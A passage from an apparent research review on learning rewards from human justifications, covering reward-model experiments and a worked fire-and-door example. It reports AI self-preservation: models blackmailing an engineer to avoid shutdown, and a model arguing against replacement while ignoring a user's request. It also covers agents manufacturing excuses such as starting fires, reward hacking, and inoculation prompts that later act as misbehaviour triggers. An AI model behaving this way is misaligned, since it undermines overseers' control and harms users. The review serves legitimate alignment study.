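4. The researchers fit a reward model to the answers. To drive, the car's controller simulates 15 possible sequences of actions, carries out the first four actions of the sequence with the highest predicted return, and plans again.

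The answers determine a label μ, which is the probability that the reward model should give to the first clip being preferred:

| Rater's answers | Label μ |
|---|---|
| Only the first clip is safe | 1 |
| Both are safe, and the first is better | 0.75 |
| Both are safe and equally good, or both are unsafe | 0.5 |
| Both are safe, and the second is better | 0.25 |
| Only the second clip is safe | 0 |

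If P is the probability that the model gives to the first clip, the loss for one comparison is

loss = − μ log P − (1 − μ) log(1 − P)

This is smallest when P equals μ. For a label of 0.75, the target difference in return is therefore log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. For a label of 1, there is no finite target, so training keeps increasing the difference.

The reason affects how strongly the model prefers one clip, but not which feature gets the credit. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and φₖ is the amount of feature k in a clip. A training step of size 1 changes the weight of that feature by

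(μ − P) × (φₖ(first clip) − φₖ(second clip))

The label appears only in the first factor, which is the same for every feature. In the fire example, a rater might say that leaving the door alone during the fire is unsafe. If the weights start at zero, those for the unharmed person and the broken door then both rise by 0.5, as they did with an ordinary label. With a label of 0.75, both would rise by 0.25, so the broken door would still get as much credit as the person's safety.

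The weaker label can slow the correction of this mistake. In the building without a fire, both runs are safe and the rater prefers the intact door, so the label is 0.75. The model gives this choice a probability of 0.38, so the weight of the broken door falls by 0.37, from 0.5 to 0.13. With ordinary labels, the same two comparisons lowered it to −0.12. Further training would still make the weight negative, because the second comparison pushes it towards −1.1.

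Stronger labels add information about the size of reward differences, which an error-free ranking lacks. As training continues, the value of a rescue grows while the penalty for a broken door stays near 1.1, so the robot becomes willing to break the door for a small chance of a rescue. A cautious designer may want this trade-off, but it comes from the designer's choice of 0.75, not from anything the rater said about doors.

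Kazantzidis and colleagues state a theorem that reward models trained this way prioritise safety. Their proof shows that comparisons with a safety reason have a larger effect on training, much as if the rater had made them several times. This makes safer behaviour more likely but does not guarantee that the fitted reward ranks every safe run above every unsafe one.

In the experiments, the car earned 10 points for each new piece of track and lost 1 for each step on grass or a kerb. The table shows averages over ten drives for several choices of label:

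| Label for safety reasons | Label for other reasons | Return | Steps on grass or kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,423 | 6.3% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 2,034 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 2,097 | 0.0% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1,986 | 0.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 446 | 47.5% |

The first row is equivalent to learning from plain preferences with ties. DROPJ left the road significantly less often than this method (p = 0.0215) but earned a significantly lower return (p = 0.0058). Its car slowed down for bends instead of cutting across the grass. An agent trained directly on the true reward earned about 2,800, but it took thousands of unsafe steps in the real environment while learning.

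The last row suggests that weak labels can discard information. The car spent almost half its time off the road, even though the labels kept the order of every pair. This may be because a label of 0.6 sets the target difference at 0.4 whether the better clip avoided a crash or only went slightly further.

Giving reasons took little extra time, with an average of 7.9 seconds per query compared with 7.4 for plain preferences with ties. A second rater disagreed with the first on 2% of the pairs that included an unsafe clip and 23% of the others. DROPJ tolerated many errors on pairs without an unsafe clip, because these errors can only move a label between 0.25 and 0.75. Errors about safety eventually ruined the results of every preference method.

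The researchers also added potholes and other cars, with a separate label for each kind of danger. When they lowered the label for hitting cars from 1 to 0.98, the car hit other cars more often, as expected. It also hit slightly more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them. Changing the strength of one reason can therefore affect how often the car hits a danger that the reason does not cover.

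### Using a reason as a statement about features

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) added questions about features to ordinary comparisons, so that a person could say more than which trajectory was better. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that this approach needs hand-designed features that users can understand.

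Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, developed the idea with choices between mushrooms and between flights. A person says which of two mushrooms they prefer, and also whose colour they prefer, whose size, and so on. The reward is a sum of separate rewards for the features, so each answer about a feature applies directly to one part of the sum. The total loss is

loss = (1 − α) × loss on whole mushrooms + α × loss on single features

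Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the answers about features count. Unlike the label in DROPJ, these answers can determine which feature gets the credit. The mushrooms are also single options rather than trajectories, so the learner does not have to spread a label over many states.

Their second idea uses the features a person doesn't mention. If someone explains a choice between two mushrooms by colour and shape, the method treats weight as irrelevant. It can then swap the mushrooms' weights, keep the person's preference, and add the result as a new comparison. Five unmentioned features allow 31 combinations of swaps. Peng and colleagues report that combining these comparisons with the original ones worked better than using either alone, and that the extra questions did not significantly increase people's effort.

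Swapping features can resolve the ambiguity left by a single comparison in the fire example. Suppose the rater prefers the run with the broken door and explains, "The person got out unharmed." The rater didn't mention the door, so the learner adds a second comparison with the doors swapped, where the preferred run has the intact door and the other run has the broken one. The original comparison raises the weights of both the person's safety and the broken door. The new one raises the weight of safety again but lowers the weight of the broken door by the same amount. The model ends up with a positive weight on the person's safety and no weight on the door, which is closer to the truth than a positive weight on broken doors.

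The same procedure fails if the rater says "there was a fire". Now both the person and the door go unmentioned, so the learner creates three new comparisons:

| What the learner swaps | Run it treats as preferred | Run it treats as worse | Matches the rater's values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | Person unharmed, door intact | Person harmed, door broken | Yes |
| Person | Person harmed, door broken | Person unharmed, door intact | No |
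| Both | Person harmed, door intact | Person unharmed, door broken | No |

The last row reverses the rater's choice. The three rows and the original comparison cancel out exactly, so the model learns nothing about the person or the door. The rater's reason was true and relevant, but because the rater cited a permitting condition, the learner discarded everything the ranking had shown.

A simple check of whether the cited feature is the same in both runs would catch this case. Both runs have a fire, so the fire alone cannot explain why one is better than the other. When the feature is the same, the designer could keep the ranking and leave out the swaps. The check would not help if only one run had a fire.

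Even when raters value the feature they cite, they may have left out others that also mattered. Peng and colleagues limit this risk by swapping only the values that appear in the pair, so that an omitted feature counts as irrelevant only to that choice. They acknowledge that some preferences do not break down into features, such as when someone prefers footballs to basketballs but has no opinion about size, colour or bounce.

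### Learning from requests for a change

Hirota and colleagues replace the comparison with a remark about a single trajectory. A person watches a robot and says, for example, "Move farther from the stove." In the framework of Jeon, Milli and Dragan, the remark can naturally be interpreted as the trajectory that would result from the change it describes.

To find that trajectory, the learner must first be trained to relate sentences to differences between trajectories. The researchers collect pairs of trajectories and, for each pair, a sentence that describes how the second differs from the first. Two neural networks turn trajectories and sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings. Training makes the embedding of the sentence, ψ, point in the same direction as the difference between the two trajectories' embeddings. This stage uses no preferences. "Move faster" correctly describes any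 pair in which the second trajectory is faster, even if the user wants the robot to slow down.

The robot then learns what a particular user prefers. If the trajectory they watched has embedding φ, the learner represents the improved version as φ + ψ. It fits a reward function to two kinds of comparison:

- The improved version is better than the trajectory the person watched.
- The improved version is better than the versions that other possible remarks would have produced.

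The second comparison assumes that people ask for the most valuable change. This can cause errors in the learned reward, because the most valuable change depends on what the robot is already doing. Suppose a user cares far more about distance from the stove than about speed, but the robot already keeps well clear of the stove and moves very slowly, so the user says "Move faster." If the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, this remark pushes the value of speed above that of distance. The researchers mostly use a neural network for the reward, which could learn that more distance stops mattering beyond a certain point.

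In two simulated robot tasks, learning from remarks reduced the error faster than learning from comparisons did. In a further study, ten people taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan. Each person gave 20 remarks in one session and made 20 comparisons in another.

| | Remarks | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| People who found the method time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| People who found it adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
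| People who found it convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

People took 11.3% less time per query when they gave remarks, even though they had to type them, because they watched one trajectory instead of two. They also rated the robot's best trajectory higher over the whole session (p < 0.05). But the study had few participants, who rated only trajectories from a small recorded set. The results show that remarks can help a robot find a trajectory people like, but not which features those people value for their own sake.

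A person may ask a robot to move away from the stove only because the stove is hot. The robot would then need to learn that distance matters when the stove is on, but the remark mentions only distance. Hirota and colleagues also note that their method handles only remarks about one feature at a time, and only about objects that appeared in the first stage of training. It cannot yet interpret a vague warning such as "Be careful around that stove."

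### Using reasons as an extra prediction target

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* trains the reward model to predict the reasons that raters mark, so the designer doesn't have to decide in advance what each reason implies about the reward. The clips show a simulated off-road vehicle with the same start, goal and obstacles, and the reasons include "safe clearance", "shorter path" and "smoothness".

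A neural network turns the measurements at each step into an internal representation. One output uses this representation to assign a reward to each step. A second output averages the representation over the preferred clip and predicts which reasons the person marked. During training, errors in either output change the shared representation, so learning to predict the reasons can make the network better at detecting clearance or smoothness.

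However, this design does not tie reasons to rewards. The network could predict "safe clearance" perfectly even if its reward output did not depend on clearance. If a rater marked "fire" as the reason for breaking the door, the network would learn to detect fires, but that alone would not make it reward fires. The design is therefore safer than rewarding every cited feature, but a correct reason may have no effect on the reward.

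The researchers collected 350 comparisons and trained reward models on 90% of them. They also tested regularisation, a penalty on large rewards and on sudden changes in reward from one step to the next. The vehicle then trained on its ordinary task reward plus the learned reward, weighted by either 0.1 or 0.2. Three annotators judged the resulting trajectories without knowing which model had produced them. Each cell gives the result for a weight of 0.1 first, then for 0.2.

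| Training of the reward model | Blind preference rate | Reached the goal safely | Distance from obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 33.1%, 23.1% | 66.7%, 65.0% | 1.82, 1.78 |
| Preferences and reasons | 65.4%, 66.6% | 73.3%, 68.3% | 1.90, 2.01 |
| Preferences and regularisation | 68.3%, 81.8% | 75.0%, 81.7% | 1.80, 2.05 |
| Preferences, reasons and regularisation | 67.2%, 80.0% | 78.3%, 73.3% | 1.99, 2.18 |

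Adding reasons to plain preferences raised the blind preference rate from 33.1% to 65.4% in one setting and from 23.1% to 66.6% in the other. Regularisation did at least as well without any information about people, so these gains are not strong evidence that people's reasons taught the model what they wanted. Once the researchers had added regularisation, reasons made almost no difference to the preference rate, and the small remaining differences were well within the variation between annotators.

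The plain model probably had a problem that either addition could fix. With only 315 training comparisons, it may have assigned erratic rewards to individual steps. Regularisation penalises erratic rewards directly, while predicting reasons may reduce them indirectly by constraining the shared representation. The plain model was also a weak baseline. In a separate evaluation, a vehicle trained on the task reward alone reached the goal safely in 67.5% of runs, about as often as one that also used the reward learned from plain preferences.

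The reasons may still have had some effect of their own. Adding them on top of regularisation increased the average distance from obstacles in both settings, and "safe clearance" was one of the reasons people could mark. However, the averages varied enough between runs that the increase could be due to chance, and in one setting the success rate fell from 81.7% to 73.3%.

A better control would shuffle the reasons across comparisons, so that the model trained on the same number of marks but with each set attached to the wrong comparison. Any advantage of the real reasons over the shuffled ones would show how much the model had learned from their content, and if there were no advantage, content could not explain the improvement.

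### Checking the reasons a language model gives

Some reward models are language models that write out their reasons before choosing the better of two answers. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these models choose for the same reasons as people. A language model splits written explanations from human experts into separate points. The reward model lists its own reasons, and another language model matches them to the human points. Each reason can match only one point, so a single vague remark cannot count as several matches. The score, called rationale consistency, is the share of the human points that the reward model's reasons match.

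In one example, a user asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called "Tips". The human expert prefers the second of two answers, mainly because the first omits the game's name and exceeds the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both choose the same answer as the expert. o3 finds three of the expert's four points, while o3-mini finds none and instead praises the second answer for its emojis and for a heading that claims the advertisements are under 100 characters.

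The best of the 19 models tested found only about 40% of the human points. Wang and colleagues use the term "deceptive alignment" for models that choose correctly for the wrong reasons. The term usually refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' goals, but these results don't require pretence. A model can learn that emojis go with good answers, just as the network in Armstrong's game learned to respond to the score bar.

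The researchers then used the human reasons for training. The reward for each judgement is a product:

reward = score for the reasons × score for the choice

The first score is higher when the model finds more of the expert's points and lists them early. Suppose the expert made four points and the model gives three reasons. If the model's first and third reasons match the expert's points, the first score is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If its first and second match, the score is (1/1 + 2/2)/4 = 0.5. The second score is 1 if the model chooses the same answer as the expert and 0 otherwise, and a model that chooses a different answer gets 0 overall, even if its reasons match.

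| | Rewarded for choices only | Rewarded for choices and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench accuracy, smaller model | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| RM-Bench accuracy, larger model | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench accuracy, smaller model | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| JudgeBench accuracy, larger model | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Human points found, same kind of data as in training | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Human points found, creative writing | 16.8% | 25.3% |

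RM-Bench and JudgeBench test whether a model can identify the better of two answers. The gains on both suggest that learning from human reasons helped the model choose between answers as well as explain its choices. When the researchers used the larger reward models to train another language model, including reasons raised its creative writing score from 62.0% to 69.1%. The gain on difficult general prompts, from 19.1% to 21.2%, was within the margin of error.

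Training on choices alone made the model's reasons worse. Before training, it had found 25.1% of the human points on the first dataset. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. With human reasons in the reward, this share fell to 0.05%. The improvement was much smaller outside the training domain, where the model found 25.3% of the human points on creative writing, only slightly more than the 23.9% it had found before training.

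Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding only the reasons. The model then made choices that contradicted its reasons, because the training did not reward correct choices. They give no figures for this failure, but it shows that a model can learn to write the reasons people would give without using them to decide.

Multiplying the two scores penalizes such contradictions, but it does not prove that the reasons cause the choice. A model could still choose on other grounds and write a list of reasons that experts would approve of. To test this, a researcher could correct a fault that the model cites, such as the missing name of the game, and see whether its preference for the other answer weakens.

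The human explanations have the same limitation. If an expert's explanation is a rationalisation, the model gets a higher reward for repeating it. The method therefore trains a model to agree with the reasons people give for their choices, which helps only as far as those reasons identify what makes an answer better.

### When the machine does the explaining

Explanations can also go from the machine to the person. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) developed REVEALE, in which an agent learns a reward from ranked trajectories and then explains it. A person says whether the explanation is acceptable, and the agent uses the answer to correct the reward. If the agent in the fire example had learned to value fires, an explanation that showed this would let the person object. But the person can only object to what the explanation reveals, so a mistake in a complicated reward could still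 go unnoticed.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot names a feature it is unsure about. It learns from demonstrations instead of rankings but faces a similar ambiguity. In the paper's example, a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table and passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to think about it.

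The researchers express this with two numbers for each feature. The weight θ is how much the person cares about the feature, and β is how much attention they pay to it while demonstrating. The probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to

e^(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + …)

Only the product of β and θ affects the demonstrations. Someone who cares a lot about the laptop (θ = 10) but gives it little attention (β = 0.1) behaves exactly like someone who cares a little (θ = 1) and gives it full attention (β = 1). This is a small version of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

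The robot deals with this in four steps:

1. It measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. A feature that varies a lot is one that the person either ignored or does not care about.
2. It compares this variation with simulated demonstrations in which the demonstrator did or did not attend to the feature, and picks out the features that the person probably neglected.
3. It tells the person, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations.
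4. It learns from all the demonstrations together, but assumes high attention to the laptop in the new ones and low attention to it in the old ones.

Twelve people tested this with a real robot arm. The robot asked for new demonstrations in three ways: without guidance, after showing what it had learned so far, or after naming the feature. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and worst available trajectories.

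| Request | Change in performance |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| The robot shows what it has learned | −0.016 |
| The robot names the feature | +0.021 |

The differences between the last condition and the other two were statistically significant, but the improvement was small and depended on the fourth step. Without that step's separate assumptions about attention, performance after naming the feature changed by −0.017, similar to the changes in the other conditions. When the researchers made those assumptions in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

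After the explanation, people usually reported concentrating on the named feature, and they became less consistent about the others. After watching what the robot had learned, by contrast, they often misidentified the feature it had trouble with. The explanation therefore helped mainly by justifying the robot's assumption about what the person was attending to. It didn't significantly reduce the effort people reported, and only five of the twelve participants liked it best.

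In principle, the method could reveal that someone does not care about a feature. If the robot asks about the laptop and the person still passes it at random distances, inattention is no longer a good explanation. But the researchers told all participants beforehand to keep the cup upright, stay close to the table, and avoid both the laptop and people. Everyone therefore had a reason to attend to the named feature, so the study did not test whether the robot could recognise indifference.

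### Testing whether people value what they cite

None of these experiments uses the causal test described earlier, which changes only one feature to find out whether people value the features they cite, though some come closer than others.

DROPJ never connects a reason to a feature, so it has no such link to test. Methods that predict reasons or match them to an expert's list treat what people say as the correct answer. Explanations like those in REVEALE let a person reject a feature that the agent wrongly values, but this relies on the person's opinion of an explanation rather than a choice between runs. Merker and colleagues suggest asking people whether a feature matters before requesting demonstrations. This would help identify features people don't care about, but someone who wants the robot to avoid the laptop only because coffee might spill on it would still say yes.

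Peng and colleagues come closest, because their learner already constructs comparisons in which some features change and others stay the same. However, it assumes the answers instead of collecting them from the rater. A designer could show the rater some of these comparisons and add others that change only the feature the rater cited. If the rater said "there was a fire", the added comparison would be between the two runs with a broken door. That comparison showed earlier that the fire's weight is zero.

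This need not take much of the rater's time. 500 ordinary comparisons take about an hour at the speed of the raters in the driving experiment. If the raters cite ten different features, one extra comparison per feature would take just over a minute.

Producing the clips is harder, because recordings seldom contain two runs that differ in only one respect. A learned simulation like the one in DROPJ might help, since a person can drive in it and stage events. But the simulation is also trained on recordings. If every recorded broken door came with a fire, it may not be able to convincingly simulate a robot breaking a door when there is no fire.

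## When generalising from justifications helps and when it harms

Until someone runs such a test, the designer has to decide how far the robot should apply the remark "there was a fire" beyond the runs it explains. The argument for applying it widely is that reasons carry over to new situations better than rankings do. The argument against is that reasons are often excuses, so an agent that learns from them will come to value excuses or manufacture them.

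### Why reasons might carry over

The argument for learning from reasons has four steps:

1. A ranking shows which run a person prefers in the circumstances of those runs. Many reward functions fit it, and they disagree about other circumstances.
2. An accurate reason names something the preference depended on. Without it, the person would have ranked the runs differently.
3. A new situation shares some circumstances with the training runs and not others. To know whether the preference still holds, the agent has to know which differences matter.
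4. The reason provides this information and the ranking does not, so an agent that learns the reason will make fewer mistakes in new situations.

The comparison between the two runs with a fire showed only that an unharmed person and a broken door have a positive combined weight, u + d > 0. Suppose the person who ranked the runs adds, "There was a fire." If the robot reads the fire as a permitting condition, it can infer that without a fire this person would have preferred the intact door, so d < 0. Together, the two inequalities give u > −d > 0. The justification replaces a comparison between runs without a fire, so nobody has to record or rank those runs.

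The robot has now learned that breaking a door is only a means to an end, which helps in situations the person never mentioned. If gas fills the room and the only way out is through the jammed door, breaking it gains 8, just as in a fire. If the robot has a key, unlocking the door has a return of 10 and breaking it only 8, so the robot uses the key.

This argument holds even if people can't observe their own mental processes and make up their reasons afterwards, as long as their rankings would change in the way those reasons imply. However, the experiments on stockings and swapped photographs show that people sometimes cite features that didn't affect their choice. A reason can also meet this condition and still mislead the robot. For example, the rater who likes broken doors can justify breaking one only in a fire, so the robot would infer that d is negative, although this rater's d is positive.

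A robot that learns the standard the rater had to meet has learned what people accept rather than what this rater values. This could still be useful. If the standard is better than the rater's taste, a robot that follows it may behave better than one that satisfies the rater.

### How an agent could learn to make excuses

The opposing argument starts from the occasions on which people give reasons:

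1. People mostly justify acts that have a visible drawback.
2. The circumstances they cite therefore tend to occur in the data alongside acts that are normally bad but that the rater preferred this time.
3. A learner that rewards whatever people cite will reward those circumstances. A more careful learner may conclude that they cancel the drawback.
4. An agent that maximises its return brings about whatever raises the return, if it can.
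5. It will therefore create the circumstances that excuse its behaviour.

In the fire example, suppose the designer again sets the weight of the cited fire to +5. Starting a fire and then breaking the door to let the person out has a learned return of 10 − 2 + 5 = 13. Leaving everything alone has a learned return of 10, so the robot starts a fire. The true returns are 8 for starting the fire and 10 for leaving everything alone.

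Any fire weight above 2 has this effect if the rescue is certain to succeed. With a weight of 5, the robot will accept some risk to the person. If the rescue works with probability q, the learned return is 10q + 3, which is greater than 10 when q is above 70%. At 75%, the robot starts the fire, although the true expected return is only 5.5.

The robot doesn't have to value fires to have a motive for starting one. It may instead have learned that a fire cancels the penalty for breaking a door. The table compares three ways of reading the same sentence:

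| How the robot reads "there was a fire" | Leave everything alone | Break the door, no fire | Start a fire, break the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires are worth +5 | 10 | 8 | 13 |
| A fire cancels the penalty for a broken door | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| A fire makes the person's safety depend on breaking the door | 10 | 8 | 8 |

If a fire cancels the penalty for breaking the door, starting a fire and breaking the door is worth the same as leaving everything alone, and any small benefit from getting through the door makes starting the fire the better plan. For example, if the robot earns 1 point for delivering a parcel inside, that plan is worth 11, compared with 10 for leaving everything alone. If a fire makes the rescue depend on the door but the penalty still applies, the same plan is worth 9, so the robot leaves everything alone.

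In an ordinary fire, all three readings lead the robot to break the door, so a designer who tests the robot only on fires that someone else started would see no difference between them.

Ranking more runs would expose some of these errors but not all. The weights u = 20, d = −6 and f = 5 match every strict preference among the four runs. They give 19 for starting a fire and breaking the door, and 20 for leaving everything alone. A robot with these weights won't start a fire in an occupied building, but it will in an empty one, where there is nobody to rescue and a fire is worth 5 while no fire is worth 0.

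One reply to the argument from excuses is that the problem is how the learner interprets the reason, since the learner in the last row of the table uses the same sentence safely. Another is that people don't accept excuses that someone has arranged. A person who sets fire to a building cannot use the fire to justify breaking its door. A robot could learn this too, if its state records who started the fire. But it could also notice a small fire and wait for it to grow, or leave a stove on, and the designer would have to anticipate each of these ways of obtaining the excuse.

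### Four conditions for safe generalisation

A simple model shows when a mistake about a cited feature causes harm. Let c(τ) be the amount of the feature in run τ, and let w be the robot's learned reward per unit. Let k be the true value of each unit in the robot's situation, whether the feature is valued directly or comes with something valued. If the robot has learned everything else correctly, its learned return is the true return plus (w − k)c(τ).

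The robot chooses run A, which has the highest learned return, while run B has the highest true return. Because A scores at least as well as B under the learned reward,

R(B) − R(A) ≤ (w − k)(c(A) − c(B))

The left side is the true return the robot loses. In the arson example, w is 5, k is 0, and the robot adds one fire, so the loss is at most 5. The actual loss is 2.

Four conditions keep this loss at zero or limit it:

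- The learner reads the feature's role correctly, so that w equals k in the training situations.
- The feature's link to what people value is the same in new situations, so that k does not change.
- The agent cannot produce the feature, so that c(A) equals c(B).
- The agent does not optimise beyond what the data support, so that c(A) stays within the range people have judged.

A designer doesn't always need all four. A correct role and a stable link together make the loss zero, even if the agent can start fires. The loss is also zero if the agent has no influence over the feature, even when the role is wrong or the link is unstable. Limiting optimisation restricts how much of the error the agent can exploit, but doesn't remove it.

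This reasoning assumes that the mistake adds a fixed reward per unit of the feature. A robot that instead thinks a fire cancels the penalty for breaking a door may cause harm even if it cannot start fires. When it has a parcel to deliver to a burning but empty room, it breaks the door to earn 1 point for the delivery, even though the 2-point penalty still applies.

### Training the same behaviour with different reasons

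In several experiments, researchers test how stated reasons affect generalisation by training a language model on similar behaviour with different explanations or permissions, then observing it in other situations. The reasons are instructions or model-written text, not justifications that human raters gave for a ranking. The experiments can therefore show how reasons affect a learner, but not how well human reasons reflect human values.

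In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) addressed unethical behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. The tests gave the model a goal and an unethical way to pursue it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The model took the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged over three kinds of test.

The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant declined such an option. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant again declined, but with more explicit ethical reasoning. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%.

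A different dataset, in which users face dilemmas and the assistant advises them, worked at least as well with about a tenth as much text. Claude rewrote each answer in this dataset to fit its constitution, a document describing the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. This step was important, as the rate was 19% without it.

These results support the argument that reasons carry over, particularly because giving advice is quite unlike acting in the test scenarios. But the extra instructions and the rewriting could have improved the answers in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasons. The company that makes the model also produced the results, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other developers might not get the same benefit.

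de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, ran a simpler test with more controls. They trained a small language model to put its answers to mathematical questions in a box, then checked whether it also boxed answers to other questions, such as requests for gift advice.

| What the training responses contained | Other answers in a box |
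|---|---|
| Boxed answers | 10.3% |
| Boxed answers and a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| The same, but without training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |
| Boxed answers and a neutral sentence about the question being one of many | 62.5% |

The added sentence states a policy without giving a reason, so it is only a rough analogue of a justification. The neutral sentence is a control of the kind the off-road vehicle experiment lacked. It produced more than half of the improvement without mentioning boxes, and de la Fuente and Conmy cannot explain why. Other irrelevant sentences had smaller effects, with rates as low as 21.5%. The content of the added sentence therefore mattered, but a comparison with no sentence at all would have exaggerated how much.

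They also compared different reasons for the same recommendation. For questions about food, pests or pets, one set of training answers cited the suffering of animals. Another kept the recommendation but gave practical reasons instead of moral ones. Models trained on the moral reasons showed more concern for animals in their answers to new questions where animals were relevant, and answered coding questions normally.

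Justifications help bad behaviour generalise in the same way, so better generalisation is an advantage only if the justification is good. When the training answers explained why the model's continued operation mattered, the model argued more strongly against being shut down or replaced in 36 new scenarios. In one scenario, it was a help-desk assistant during an account migration, and it kept recommending that it remain available even though the user repeatedly asked for a short incident note.

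Training the small model on explanations written by GPT-4.1 instilled the two traits more strongly than training it on its own explanations, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on difficult science questions more.

### Training with an excuse

Developers can also use an excuse to stop a model from generalising too far from bad behaviour. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove it when they use the model. Much like the fire, the instruction accounts for the behaviour, so the examples are weaker evidence that the behaviour is good in general.

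*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with mathematical answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When they included an instruction about capitals instead, the model later often answered in Spanish but not in capitals.

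They applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly elsewhere. A model that learns to write insecure code, for example, may start to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost completely prevented this wider misbehaviour, although the model still learned to write insecure code.

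The content of the instruction mattered. A prompt saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors worked, but a similarly worded prompt that did not mention errors failed. In another experiment, the researchers taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The same approach was less effective for a character called Alice, who used capitals.

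Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same short title, tested the method on an accompanying feature. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews on a dataset where every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 out of 4 and every other review scored 2 or less. In the test data, reviews that mentioned ambiance had the lower scores. Models trained with an instruction saying that reviews about ambiance were more positive did much better on this test than models trained without it. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading correlation. Instructions that named another feature, such as food or shoe size, helped much less.

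This is good evidence for the condition that the learner must interpret the feature's role correctly. The training answers stayed the same, but explaining them accurately changed what the model learned. However, the researchers knew about the misleading feature and could name it. A designer who doesn't know whether a rater values fires can't confidently write the corresponding instruction.

The method is also sensitive to wording. In one experiment, users offered correct solutions to math problems, and the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" during training reduced this tendency. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

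### When a permission becomes a trigger

If a model learns that an excuse explains bad behaviour, it may behave badly when it encounters something similar to the excuse. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this with insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. An earlier study had found that stating this purpose prevented emergent misalignment, even though the same code caused it when no such purpose was given.

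GPT-4.1 models trained on these requests gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. When the researchers presented the questions as preparation for a class and stated that the purpose was legitimate, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. One answer to a question about gender roles began by saying that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either case, so the wording of the questions alone cannot explain the difference. The effect did not clearly appear in GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers to only 0.3% of the class-related questions.

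Permission to write insecure code for a class does not extend to expressing contempt for women. The model had linked the teaching context to misbehaviour in general, so the stable-link condition was not met. A robot would make a comparable mistake if it learned to break doors during fires and then also broke windows and furniture and injured people whenever it smelled smoke.

An instruction used in training can also have effects that its meaning would not predict. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that, without inoculation, led it to call itself Hitler in 31% of responses to a question about its name in a particular format. When they added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, most of the resulting models almost never gave that name in tests without an instruction, but gave it almost every time when the original instruction was present.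 Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the behaviour back. The results varied widely between training runs, and with another inoculation prompt, only prompts that closely resembled it still triggered the behaviour.

Two other experiments suggest that similarity matters more than meaning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers used an invented token to mark the context in which a model misbehaved. The model often still misbehaved when they negated the prompt or replaced the token with English synonyms. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt revives the suppressed behaviour more strongly if the model's internal activity resembles its activity under the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted the effect better than comparisons of the text alone, so measuring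 it could help developers find dangerous prompts before release.

Training a model on its own responses reduces the problem but does not remove it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for false answers. When they repeated that prompt after training, 11.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own false answers, compared with 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. After training on its own answers, the model showed no misalignment under prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning. In a related experiment, adding written reasoning to the training data also helped.

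This matters for commercial training, where models usually learn from their own attempts through reinforcement learning. According to Dubiński and colleagues, a November 2025 study by Anthropic researchers found that inoculation prompting substantially reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how training scores a task. Most of the experiments described here used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate fixed examples, so their numbers may not apply to reinforcement learning.

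These experiments support both opposing arguments. The excuse made the model behave better in ordinary situations and worse in situations that resembled the excuse. A developer who tests only ordinary situations would see only the benefit.

### Justifications that the agent can supply

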